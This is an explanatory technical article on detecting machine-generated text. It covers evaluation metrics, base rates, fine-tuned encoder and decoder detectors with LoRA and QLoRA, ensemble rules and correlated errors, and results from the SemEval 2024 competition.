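# Fine-tuned language models and ensembles as detectors of generated text: what large comparisons show

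## What a detector does and how detectors are compared

A detector of generated text is a program that reads a passage and estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly picking a token from those probabilities. Teachers run detectors on essays, and researchers run them on whole archives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised.

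Developers' own figures do not show which detector works best. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of over six million generated texts, notes that many detectors come with claims of 99% accuracy or more, but very few have been tested on the same texts. A fair comparison needs common texts and an agreed way of scoring, because two respectable metrics can rank the same two detectors in opposite order.

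### From a text to a verdict

A detector is a function s that maps a text x to a score s(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be generated. The text counts as generated if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. PAN, a long-running series of workshops on text forensics, asks competitors for such a score. Under the rules of its *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, a score below 0.5 means human, a score above 0.5 means generated, and exactly 0.5 means that the detector gives no answer.

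Raising the threshold protects human writers and lets more generated text through; lowering it does the reverse. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the limit on how far any detector can escape this trade. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human source produces the text x and P_A(x) the probability that an AI source does, and let the two sources be equally common. The best possible rule picks the likelier source for each text, and it still errs with probability

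½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)},

where the sum runs over all possible texts. That is half the overlap between the two distributions. Error-free detection would require that no text could come from both sources. A longer passage may carry more evidence and so shrink the overlap, but for a passage of given length no cleverness in the detector removes it.

Classifying text as either human-written or generated is a simplification, because people also write drafts that a model then polishes. Visokay and colleagues group such pages with fully generated ones. Other researchers keep them separate, and this choice can greatly change how good a detector appears.

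### The families of detector

The simplest detectors count features of a text. One standard baseline weights each word by how often it appears in the text and how rare it is in other texts, then feeds the weights to a linear classifier. Other detectors measure style. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, built one from more than 60 features, including punctuation, readability indices and the density of stock phrases such as "in summary".

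A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples of human and generated text. It runs the passage through an existing language model and examines the probabilities. The usual starting point is log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Generated text tends to have low perplexity, since a model writes what models find probable. The trouble is that the prompt, which the detector never sees, also affects perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, illustrate this with a passage that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist: without the prompt, the pairing of words looks so improbable that a perplexity test takes the author for a human. Their detector, Binoculars, therefore computes a ratio:

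B(x) = log-perplexity of x under one model ÷ log-cross-perplexity of two closely related models on x.

The denominator measures how poorly one model's next-token predictions match the other's, averaged over the same positions. It estimates how unpredictable the passage would be for any machine. The capybara text scores 0.73, below the detector's threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classes it as generated. Because a low B indicates generated text, researchers flip its sign when they compare Binoculars with other detectors.

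Most strong detectors are fine-tuned language models, meaning trained models that have been trained further on labelled examples of a new task. Developers often start with an encoder such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which reads the whole text in both directions. They add a small output layer, train the whole model on human and generated texts, and use the probability that the layer assigns to "generated" as the score. A decoder such as Llama or Qwen, which normally generates text by predicting the next token, can also be fine-tuned as a detector. Open Pangram, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B.

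Researchers can also ask a chat model whether an AI or a human wrote a text. To get a score, they use the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted replies. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, the score is P(AI) ÷ (P(AI) + P(HUMAN)).

An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors into one decision. For instance, Spiegel and Macko combined the predictions of fine-tuned models with zero-shot statistical measures in *KInIT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*.

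### What a shared protocol fixes and what it leaves free

A shared protocol applies the same test texts, metrics and scoring rules to every detector. The most common form is the shared task, a research competition in which teams submit systems and the organisers score them. PAN has run 82 of these since 2007, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). In PAN's detection task, teams submit their software, and the organisers run it on unlabelled test texts in an environment with no outside connection. The rules require the software to judge each text independently of the rest. RAID's creators instead published most of the data, withheld the labels for 10% of it, and let anyone submit scores for that portion to a public leaderboard.

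Hiding the test labels stops a team from tuning its detector to them, but the labels can still be wrong. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that two of the prepared splits in DetectRL, a popular benchmark, label 33% of the human texts as machine-written, so it used the benchmark's raw texts instead. A detector can also score well by measuring length if one class of texts is longer than the other, so Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a generated one within 20% of its word count.

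The protocol must also specify how to average results. Suppose a detector catches 90% of 900 texts from one generator (the language model that produced a text) and 30% of 100 texts from another. It catches 84% of all 1,000 texts, but its average rate across the two generators is 60%. Both figures are correct, but pooling the texts strongly favours a detector that specialises in the more common generator.

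Comparisons of detectors often don't restrict training data. The rules of SemEval's 2024 task on generated text, however, forbade additional training data so that teams would compete on method alone. RAID's leaderboard has no such rule, but it separates detectors trained on RAID from the others. Most comparisons don't restrict model size either, so a win may be due to a larger model as much as to a better method.

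Comparisons differ most in how they set the threshold. PAN cuts every detector's scores at 0.5, which lowers the results of teams whose scores run too high or too low. Dugan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at the point where it flags 5% of RAID's human texts. A detector that ranks texts well but scores them on an unusual scale will therefore do better under RAID's rules than under PAN's.

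### The metrics, worked on fifteen texts

Take ten human and five generated texts, and let two invented detectors score them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human texts | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Five generated texts | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.35, 0.15 |

With the threshold at 0.5, detector A flags all five generated texts and one human text. Detector B flags three generated texts and no human texts. The true positive rate (TPR, also known as recall or sensitivity) is the share of generated texts that a detector flags, which is 100% for A and 60% for B. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of generated texts that it misses, 0% for A and 40% for B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags, 10% for A and 0% for B.

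Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 14 of 15 for A and 13 of 15 for B. It is misleading when the classes differ in size. A program that called every text human would be right on ten of these fifteen. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the share of human texts correctly left unflagged, gives that program only 50%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are generated. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. It ignores human texts correctly left unflagged, so a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.89 on a test set in which 80% of the texts are generated.

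Two further metrics use the scores themselves. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the true label (1 for generated, 0 for human), so lower is better; PAN reports one minus this value. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Of the 50 such pairs here, Detector A ranks 45 correctly, since each generated text scores higher than all but one of the human texts. Detector B ranks 39 correctly, because the three generated texts it confidently detects each score higher than all ten human texts, and the other two score higher than seven and two.

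TPR at 1% FPR is the share of generated texts that a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of human texts. With ten human texts, the detector can flag none of them. Detector A's threshold must then be above 0.9, where it catches no generated texts. Detector B can still catch three of the five generated texts without flagging a human one.

| Metric | Detector A | Detector B |
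|---|---|---|
| TPR at threshold 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| FPR at threshold 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 83% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| TPR with no human text flagged | 0% | 60% |

A reader who wants to rank texts would choose A, and one who must not accuse an honest student would choose B. Real detectors can also rank texts well but perform poorly at a low FPR. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught under 20% of generated texts at 1% FPR. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) attributes this discrepancy to AUROC giving equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, including rates at which nobody would use a detector. AUROC can still show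 whether a score carries any information, but it is a poor guide to performance at low FPRs.

Studies set different limits on the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags as generated. RAID uses 5%, Tufts and colleagues use 1%, and Hans and colleagues use 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand. Measuring a rate that low requires a very large collection of human texts.

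PAN ranks detectors by the average of five measures: AUROC, the complement of the Brier score, F1, C@1 and F0.5u. The last two account for refusals to answer. C@1 is a form of accuracy that scores each refusal at the detector's average accuracy on the texts it does answer. F0.5u is similar to F1 but gives more weight to precision and counts every refusal as a missed generated text.

### When the test texts differ from the training texts

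A test is in-distribution when its texts come from the same sources, topics and generators as the training texts. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test texts, in topic, genre, generator or period. Baidya and colleagues measured both conditions with the same detectors. They fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on answers by people and by ChatGPT to questions from several fields. It reached an AUROC of 0.991 and an accuracy of 89% on held-back answers of the same kind. They then tested it on answers from a Reddit forum and from another generator, Mistral-7B. AUROC fell to 0.876 and accuracy to 57%, which is little better than guessing would be on a test set with equal numbers of human and generated texts.

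Those two drops are different failures. An AUROC of 0.876 guarantees that some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 75%, so the detector still largely ranked generated answers above human ones. But its scores had shifted, and the average human answer in the new set scored 0.85. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found a milder case in Kazakh, where a fine-tuned encoder with an AUROC of 0.998 flagged 7.6% of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5. False positive rates at that threshold also vary widely between detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports rates on RAID's human texts that range from 0% for Binoculars to 99% for GLTR, with Fast-DetectGPT at 23%. All three are zero-shot detectors.

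The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on human texts like those the detector will be used on. Dugan and colleagues could do this exactly because they had the benchmark's human texts, but a university can't set a threshold on next term's essays in advance. Ozaman set thresholds on 391 passages and applied them unchanged to others. Even when the passages are of the same kind, a threshold set for a 1% FPR on a sample of that size has a true FPR anywhere between 0.4% and 2.6% in 95% of random samples.

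Zero-shot detectors have no labelled training set, but their language models were trained on some texts and not others. Binoculars, with its usual pair of models, caught only 15% of the non-English generated texts in the multilingual benchmark of Visokay and colleagues. Detection also depends on how a text was produced. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) found that, at an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 93.5% of texts written entirely by a model but 15.1% of human texts rewritten by a model. The second figure is a failure only if rewritten human texts should count as generated.

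### What a flag is worth

None of the rates so far answers the question that a teacher has on seeing a flag, namely how likely it is that this text is generated. The answer depends on the base rate, the share π of generated texts among all the texts that the detector reads. By Bayes' theorem,

P(generated | flagged) = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common generated text is among the texts it reads. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% reads 10,000 texts. If 10% of them are generated, it flags 900 of the 1,000 generated texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are generated, it flags 90 of the 100 generated texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 48% of its flags are correct.

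The share of flags that are correct varies more with the base rate when the FPR is higher. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Its flags are correct 95% of the time when half of the essays are generated, but only about 16% of the time when 1% are. A score of "98% AI-generated" does not necessarily mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. The number may be a rescaled score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look machine-written, and even a true probability would hold only for the base rate that the detector's developers assumed.

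Base rates vary widely in practice. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of American newspapers that detected AI use in roughly 9% of articles from the summer of 2025, compared with the 24% for web pages. At base rates of 9% and 24%, about 90% and 97% of the flags from the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would be correct, respectively, if its error rates held on such texts. Precision in a benchmark also depends on the benchmark's base rate. This detector has a precision of 99% when half the texts are generated and 48% when 1% are.

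## How a language model becomes a detector, and how detectors are combined

A language model turns a passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers it can use to predict words. To make a detector, a developer adds an output layer that turns one of those vectors into a score. The method is the same for encoders with a few hundred million weights and decoders with many billions. Developers differ in how many of the weights they change during training and in whether they combine the finished detector with others.

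### From tokens to a trained detector

A tokeniser splits the passage into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Many encoders take at most 512 tokens, so the developer has to truncate a longer passage or score it in pieces. The model then computes a vector of d numbers for each token. In an encoder, the vector at any position can carry information about the whole passage, and developers usually use the one at a marker that the tokeniser places at the start. In a decoder, each vector depends only on its own token and those before it, so the last token is the natural choice because only its vector can reflect the whole passage. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, pad short texts on the left so that the last position always holds a real token.

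Call the chosen vector h. The new layer multiplies it by a weight vector w, adds a number b and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w·h + b,  p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the detector's score. Before training, w is random and p means nothing. Training compares p with the label y (1 for generated, 0 for human) through the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

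A generated text with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The derivative of L with respect to z is simply p − y, so confident mistakes push hardest on the model. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, gives the effect of each weight θ on the loss, and the optimiser moves every trainable weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

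θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where η is the learning rate. The program repeats this for batch after batch of texts, usually over several passes through the training set.

When one class is much larger than the others, the detector can lower its loss by favouring that class. Gu and Meng (2024) faced this problem in *AISPACE at SemEval-2024 task 8*, where they trained models to identify whether a human or one of five generators had written a text. They multiplied each text's loss by N ÷ (C·N_c), where N is the number of training texts, C the number of classes and N_c the number of texts in that class. Human texts made up 63,351 of their 127,755 examples and got a weight of 0.34, while the 9,998 texts from the generator BLOOMZ got 2.13. The weighting raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 90.5% to 91.5% on the development set, the labelled texts used to check a system before the final test.

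Routine training settings affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Training for five passes over the data instead of three raised accuracy to 97.3%. Lowering the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00002 then raised it to 98.0%, but lowering it to 0.00001 gave only 94.3%. Two other models, DeBERTa-large and XLNet-large, both reached 97.3%. A comparison of fine-tuned detectors is therefore partly a comparison of how thoroughly their developers tuned them.

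### How much of the model to train

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, of which RoBERTa-base has 125 million and RoBERTa-large 355 million. The optimiser also keeps running statistics for each weight, which raises memory use to three times what is needed just to load the model, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). That is manageable for an encoder, but *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a decoder with 65 billion weights needs more than 780 GB, far more than any single graphics card of the time had.

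LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They keep each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling constant. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins exactly from the original model. Training changes only A and B, so it adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the count is as follows:

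| Method | Numbers trained in this matrix | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA or QLoRA, r = 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| LoRA or QLoRA, r = 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| New output layer only | 0 | 0% |

Training fewer weights need not reduce accuracy. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues report an average score of 87.2 for RoBERTa-base with 0.3 million trained weights, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million are trained. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ once, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

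QLoRA also shrinks the fixed part. Dettmers and colleagues store W₀ in 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 different values, and space those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow. Each small block of weights has its own scaling constant. For every calculation the program converts the stored weights back to 16 bits and adds the output of the adapter, so an input x gives

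y = dequantise(W₀)·x + (α/r)·BAx.

Training passes corrections back through the fixed matrix but changes only A and B. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model this way takes under 48 GB of memory, which fits on one professional graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues matched the results of full fine-tuning on general language tasks, as long as they attached adapters to every linear layer. The rank r made little difference.

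Detector developers quickly adopted the method. Spiegel and Macko used it on Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B with r = 64 and α = 16. In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) continued this work by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, and the resulting system won at PAN in 2025. Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025) ran the experiments in *Unibuc*, with models of up to 8 billion weights, on one consumer graphics card.

The method that takes the least computation leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the new output layer. For a model with d = 4,096, that means training 4,097 numbers. Gromadzki and colleagues used a close variant of this method with 16 decoders of 3 to 15 billion weights. Their layer scores each token separately, using that token's vector joined to the last token's, so it has twice as many weights. They hoped that token-level scores would work better on texts that mix human and generated passages.

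A layer this small can be enough. Marchitan and colleagues fed vectors from Qwen3-0.6B, without fine-tuning it, to a logistic regression, which is mathematically the same as the output layer above. This got an F1 of 0.995 on PAN's development set, while the same model fine-tuned with QLoRA got 0.993. On texts that resemble the training set, the original vectors already separated the classes almost perfectly, so fine-tuning had little room to improve the result.

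Freezing has mixed results on less familiar texts. In *Enhancing AI Text Detection with Frozen Pretrained Encoders and Ensemble Learning*, Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on PAN's data and tested them on 3,000 texts from another competition, COLING 2025. Freezing the first five layers raised the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3-large from 80.8% to 83.5% and of XLM-RoBERTa-large from 72.9% to 77.1%, but lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa detector originally from OpenAI from 79.6% to 74.8%. Because freezing hurt one of the three models, the paper's conclusion that it helps consistently is too strong.

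### One encoder, several tasks

A training set often records more than whether a text is human or generated. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Team Advacheck at PAN*, used the extra labels by connecting three output layers, or heads, to a single DeBERTa encoder. One head separates human from generated text. Another predicts the genre (essay, news or fiction), and a third predicts the family of the generator (GPT, Mistral, Gemini or Llama). In general form, the loss for such a multi-task detector is

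L = L_origin + λ₁·L_genre + λ₂·L_family,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the side tasks count. All the heads depend on the same vector, so the encoder must find features that serve every task. The hope is that a feature useful for only one of them, by coincidence, will have less influence. Knowing the genre may also help directly, since a phrase that is odd in a news report can be ordinary in a story.

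Voznyuk and colleagues first trained the heads alone, with the encoder frozen, and then trained everything together. Otherwise, the randomly initialized heads would have caused large, meaningless updates to the encoder. At run time the detector uses only the head that predicts a text's origin, so the side tasks add no computation.

The detector averaged 0.995 across PAN's five measures on the validation set, according to the results table, but the abstract gives 99.95%. It is unclear how much the side tasks contributed to this score, because the tables don't include the same encoder trained only to predict origin.

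### What a fine-tuned detector learns

Cross-entropy has a useful property. If a model were flexible enough and had unlimited training data, the score that minimises the loss would be the true probability that the text is generated:

p(x) = π·P_A(x) ÷ (π·P_A(x) + (1 − π)·P_H(x)),

where P_A and P_H are the same as in Schnell's limit and π is now the share of generated texts in the training set. With equal classes and a threshold of 0.5, this gives the best possible rule. A zero-shot detector instead reduces the passage to a statistic that someone chose in advance, and any difference between human and generated text that this statistic ignores is lost to it. Fine-tuning can exploit every regularity that separates the classes, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

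Ozaman trained a logistic regression on 23 surface statistics of Kazakh passages, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rates of punctuation and digits. Even this simple classifier caught 78.8% of the generated passages, more than any zero-shot detector in the comparison, although its false positive rate of 2.2% was about twice theirs.

However, P_A and P_H in the formula describe only the training set. If its human texts come from web pages with leftover menu items and its generated texts are clean, then menu items are evidence of a human author, and using them lowers the detector's loss. Training does not distinguish such an accident of the data from a lasting trait of machine prose. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the features that best separated the classes in the training domain were also the most likely to change with domain, formatting and text length.

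In the validation results that Voznyuk and colleagues report, PAN's baseline linear classifier on word weights had an AUROC of 0.996, slightly above the 0.994 of their multi-task DeBERTa and well above the 0.918 of Binoculars, another baseline. DeBERTa had the higher average score mainly because its outputs were closer to 0 or 1, on the correct side. The linear classifier's result gives some reason for suspicion, because the distinctive vocabulary it relies on may be particular to these generated texts rather than common to all generated text.

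Visokay and colleagues measured how much worse a fine-tuned detector performs outside its own data. The detector, Open Pangram, was fine-tuned on part of a dataset called EditLens. Its TPR on generated English text was 90% when the test portion of EditLens was included and 72.5% when it was excluded. They had set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on EditLens, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Binoculars flagged 2.8% of the mixed pages. Open Pangram's false positives also clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. A pattern learned in one setting may even mislead a detector in another. On Ozaman's Kazakh passages, one public RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.292, so it usually rated human text as more likely to be generated than text that actually was.

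### Rules for combining detectors

If detectors rely on different accidental patterns, combining them might cancel some of their errors. Suppose m detectors give a text the scores p₁, …, p_m.

A majority vote classifies a text as generated if more than half of the detectors have p_j ≥ τ_j. Each detector has its own threshold τ_j, so their scores need not share a scale. Spiegel and Macko set thresholds separately for each language to maximize TPR minus FPR, and they combined the detectors in two steps. Three zero-shot measures (entropy, token rank and Binoculars) vote first. The result then counts as one vote alongside the fine-tuned Falcon and Mistral, so it matters only when those two disagree. On the test set, Falcon classified 91.0% of texts correctly, Mistral 90.3%, the zero-shot vote 83.3% and the full ensemble 95.0%.

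Soft voting averages the scores before applying a threshold:

P = (p₁ + … + p_m) ÷ m.

If three detectors give a text scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, a majority vote labels it "human", but the average of 0.62 labels it "generated". Averaging uses the information in a confident score, but it also lets one overconfident detector outweigh two whose scores fall just below the threshold. A weighted average, P = Σ w_j·p_j, where p_j is the score from detector j and the weights w_j sum to 1, can give better detectors more influence. Some systems also vary the weights with each detector's confidence in the particular text. A simpler rule flags a text when any detector does, which catches more generated texts but also includes every detector's false positives.

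Stacking trains a second classifier on the detectors' scores. In its simplest form this is a logistic regression,

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁p₁ + … + a_m·p_m)),

though developers often use decision trees, which can learn rules such as "trust detector 2 only if detector 1 is unsure". The second classifier should learn from texts that the detectors did not train on. Otherwise it sees them at their unrealistic best and trusts them too much.

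Gating selects one expert for each text, so P = p_{g(x)}(x), where g(x) is the number of the chosen detector. Spiegel and Macko tried this with a separate encoder for each known language and Mistral for the rest. Accuracy was 98.8% on the development set, which some of the experts had trained on, and 58.2% on the test set. Stopping training early to limit overfitting raised test accuracy to 84.2%. Each expert learns from only part of the data, and the other detectors can't outvote it when it is wrong.

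Pudasaini and colleagues combined the probabilities from the same group of fine-tuned models in several ways. They tried soft voting, bagging (many second classifiers trained on random resamples), gradient boosting (small decision trees added one at a time to correct the remaining errors) and a two-level stack.

| Rule | F1 on PAN 2025 validation texts | F1 on COLING 2025 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.977 (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.838 (Longformer) |
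| Soft voting | 0.988 | 0.832 |
| Bagged decision trees | 0.988 | 0.840 |
| Bagged support vector classifiers | 0.989 | 0.832 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.988 | 0.825 |
| Two-level stack | 0.987 | 0.820 |

Every rule beat the best single model on familiar texts. On the COLING texts only one did, by 0.002, too small a margin to mean much with 3,000 texts. The most elaborate rule came last in both columns. The comparison with Longformer, the best single model on the COLING texts, is a little unfair because nobody could have known beforehand that it would do best. A developer choosing by the PAN results would have picked DeBERTa, which scored 0.808 on the COLING texts, below every ensemble. Here, combining models mainly reduced the risk of choosing the wrong one.

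### Why it matters whether detectors err together

Take three detectors that are each right on 90% of texts. If their errors are independent, a majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

Suppose three detectors each err on 10% of texts, and a majority vote decides. If they always err on the same texts, the vote also errs on 10%, so two of the detectors add nothing. The vote can even be less accurate than each detector alone. If each pair errs together on a different 5% of texts, while the remaining detector is right, each detector still errs on 10% of texts, but the vote errs on 15%.

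Real cases lie in between, and researchers often describe them with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for identical ones. In a simple model, the three detectors act as a single detector on a share φ of texts and independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong on 2.8% + 7.2% × φ of texts, which is 4.7% at φ = 0.27 and 5.9% at φ = 0.43. Adding detectors removes only the independent part of the error, so the error rate cannot fall below 10% × φ. Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of m scores each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], which never falls below ρσ².

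Detectors trained on the same data may make the same mistakes for many reasons. They learn from the same mislabelled examples and accidental cues, and they lack examples of the same genres and generators. Often their underlying language models also learned from similar text. Human and generated text also overlap, which makes some passages hard for every detector. Voting may therefore add little when the classifiers share their input. Marchitan and colleagues found that a majority vote of four classifiers using the same Qwen vectors averaged 0.995 on PAN's measures, while logistic regression alone averaged 0.996. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studies generated images, counts its ensemble of five scores as only three detectors because three of the scores come from versions of one architecture.

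Ensembles are more common than direct measurements of how detectors' errors correlate. Visokay and colleagues provide some of the clearest measurements, for open Pangram, Binoculars and Pangram 4, a commercial detector from open Pangram's developer. Within each class of text, they compared how often two detectors flagged the same text with how often they would if they were independent.

| Texts | φ, open Pangram and Pangram 4 | φ, open Pangram and Binoculars |
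|---|---|---|
| 2,891 generated texts from RAID | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 400 generated English texts from a multilingual benchmark | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 258 texts co-written by people and models | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Human web pages from before 2022 | about 0 | about 0 |

On RAID and the co-written texts, the errors of Pangram 4 and open Pangram, two supervised detectors from the same developer, overlap more than those of open Pangram and the zero-shot detector Binoculars. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that open Pangram missed and only 4% of those it caught. On the small English set, open Pangram's errors overlap more with those of Binoculars, so using different methods does not guarantee different errors. Text length does not explain the overlap, since the RAID correlations barely change among texts of similar length.

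The result for human text is more encouraging. Of 1.77 million English and partly English pages, open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Open Pangram alone flagged about 10% of these pages and Binoculars about 3%, so requiring both to agree cuts the FPR to 0.3%. On RAID, the same requirement lowers the TPR from 72% for open Pangram alone to 58%. A user who fears false accusations might well accept that trade. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) similarly found that a weighted combination of RoBERTa, a zero-shot measure and a style classifier flagged 5.8% of 1,000 human academic documents, substantially fewer than RoBERTa alone.

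Detectors with different architectures also differ somewhat in which generators' text they detect well. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared two detectors that locate generated passages inside a text, built on the decoder Mistral-7B and the encoder mmBERT. The rank correlation between their results across generators was only 0.40, so a generator that was hard for one detector was often fairly easy for the other.

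### What each design costs to run

A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so the number of weights gives a rough estimate of the computation it needs. By that measure, a 14.7-billion-weight decoder needs about 40 times the computation of RoBERTa-large. Storing weights at low precision reduces memory more reliably than computation, because the program must convert them back to higher precision before using them.

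Fine-tuned detectors can take less computation to run than zero-shot ones, although they must first be trained. Open Pangram runs one model of about 3 billion weights, while Binoculars in its usual form runs two of 7 billion each. Visokay and colleagues measured 30.1 texts per second for open Pangram and 10.6 for Binoculars. At those speeds, their 5.1 million pages would take about two days with open Pangram and five and a half with Binoculars.

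Voting, averaging and stacking must run every detector on every text, which accounts for almost all of their computation. An ensemble like that of Marchitan and colleagues needs less, because its four small classifiers share a single pass through the language model. Gating must store all the experts but runs only one of them, plus the program that chooses it. Adding detectors can quickly increase the computation required. Gromadzki and colleagues' best single detector has 14.7 billion weights, their ensemble of six has 69 billion and their ensemble of 21 has 416 billion, or 28 times as many as the single model.

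## SemEval 2024 and COLING 2025: the first large competitions

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Task 8 of its 2024 edition tested fine-tuned encoders, fine-tuned decoders and ensembles on the same texts, and about 125 teams entered the English track alone. Its generators, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The main difficulty, which remains today, was that teams trained on one kind of text and then had to set a threshold for another.

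### SemEval's surprise essays

SemEval had three subtasks. In Subtask A, teams had to decide whether a person or a model had written each text, with one track for English and one for several languages. In Subtask B, they had to name the source of an English text, either a person or one of five generators. Subtask C used texts begun by a person and continued by a model, and teams had to find the word where the model took over.

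The English training set for Subtask A contained 63,351 human and 56,400 generated texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews. The test set contained only student essays, a genre missing from the training set, and the organisers added GPT-4 as a surprise generator. Teams in the multilingual track trained on English, Chinese, Urdu, Bulgarian and Indonesian, but the test texts were in English, Arabic, German and Italian. Arabic and German had appeared only in the small development set, and Italian had not appeared at all. Teams had about three weeks to submit and saw no test scores during that time. Subtasks A and B ranked teams by accuracy, so a good detector with a badly placed threshold could rank low in Subtask A.

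| Track | Place and team | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, English | 1. Genaios | Token probabilities from four Llama-2 models, read by a small trained transformer | 96.9% |
| | 2. USTC-BUPT | RoBERTa trained to ignore the domain | 96.1% |
| | Baseline | RoBERTa | 88.5% |
| A, multilingual | 1. USTC-BUPT | Llama-2-70B vectors for English, fine-tuned mT5 for other languages | 96.0% |
| | 2. FI Group | XLM-RoBERTa-large, combining several of its layers | 95.9% |
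| | 3. KInIT | Two fine-tuned 7B decoders and three zero-shot measures | 95.0% |
| | Baseline | XLM-RoBERTa | 80.9% |
| B | 1. AISPACE | Soft vote of several fine-tuned models | 90.9% |
| | 2. Unibuc-NLP | Fine-tuned transformer with extra data from Subtask A | 87.0% |
| | Baseline | Organisers' model | 74.6% |
| C | 1. TM-TREK | Vote of several XLNet models | Off by 15.7 words on average |
| | Baseline | Organisers' model | Off by 21.5 words on average |

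Genaios won the English track with a cross between a zero-shot and a trained detector. For each token, it recorded the log-probability of the actual token, the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely, and the entropy of the prediction. It then trained a classifier on the whole sequence of these numbers, whereas a zero-shot detector would average them over the passage. The team came only 35th in the multilingual track, with 75.7%.

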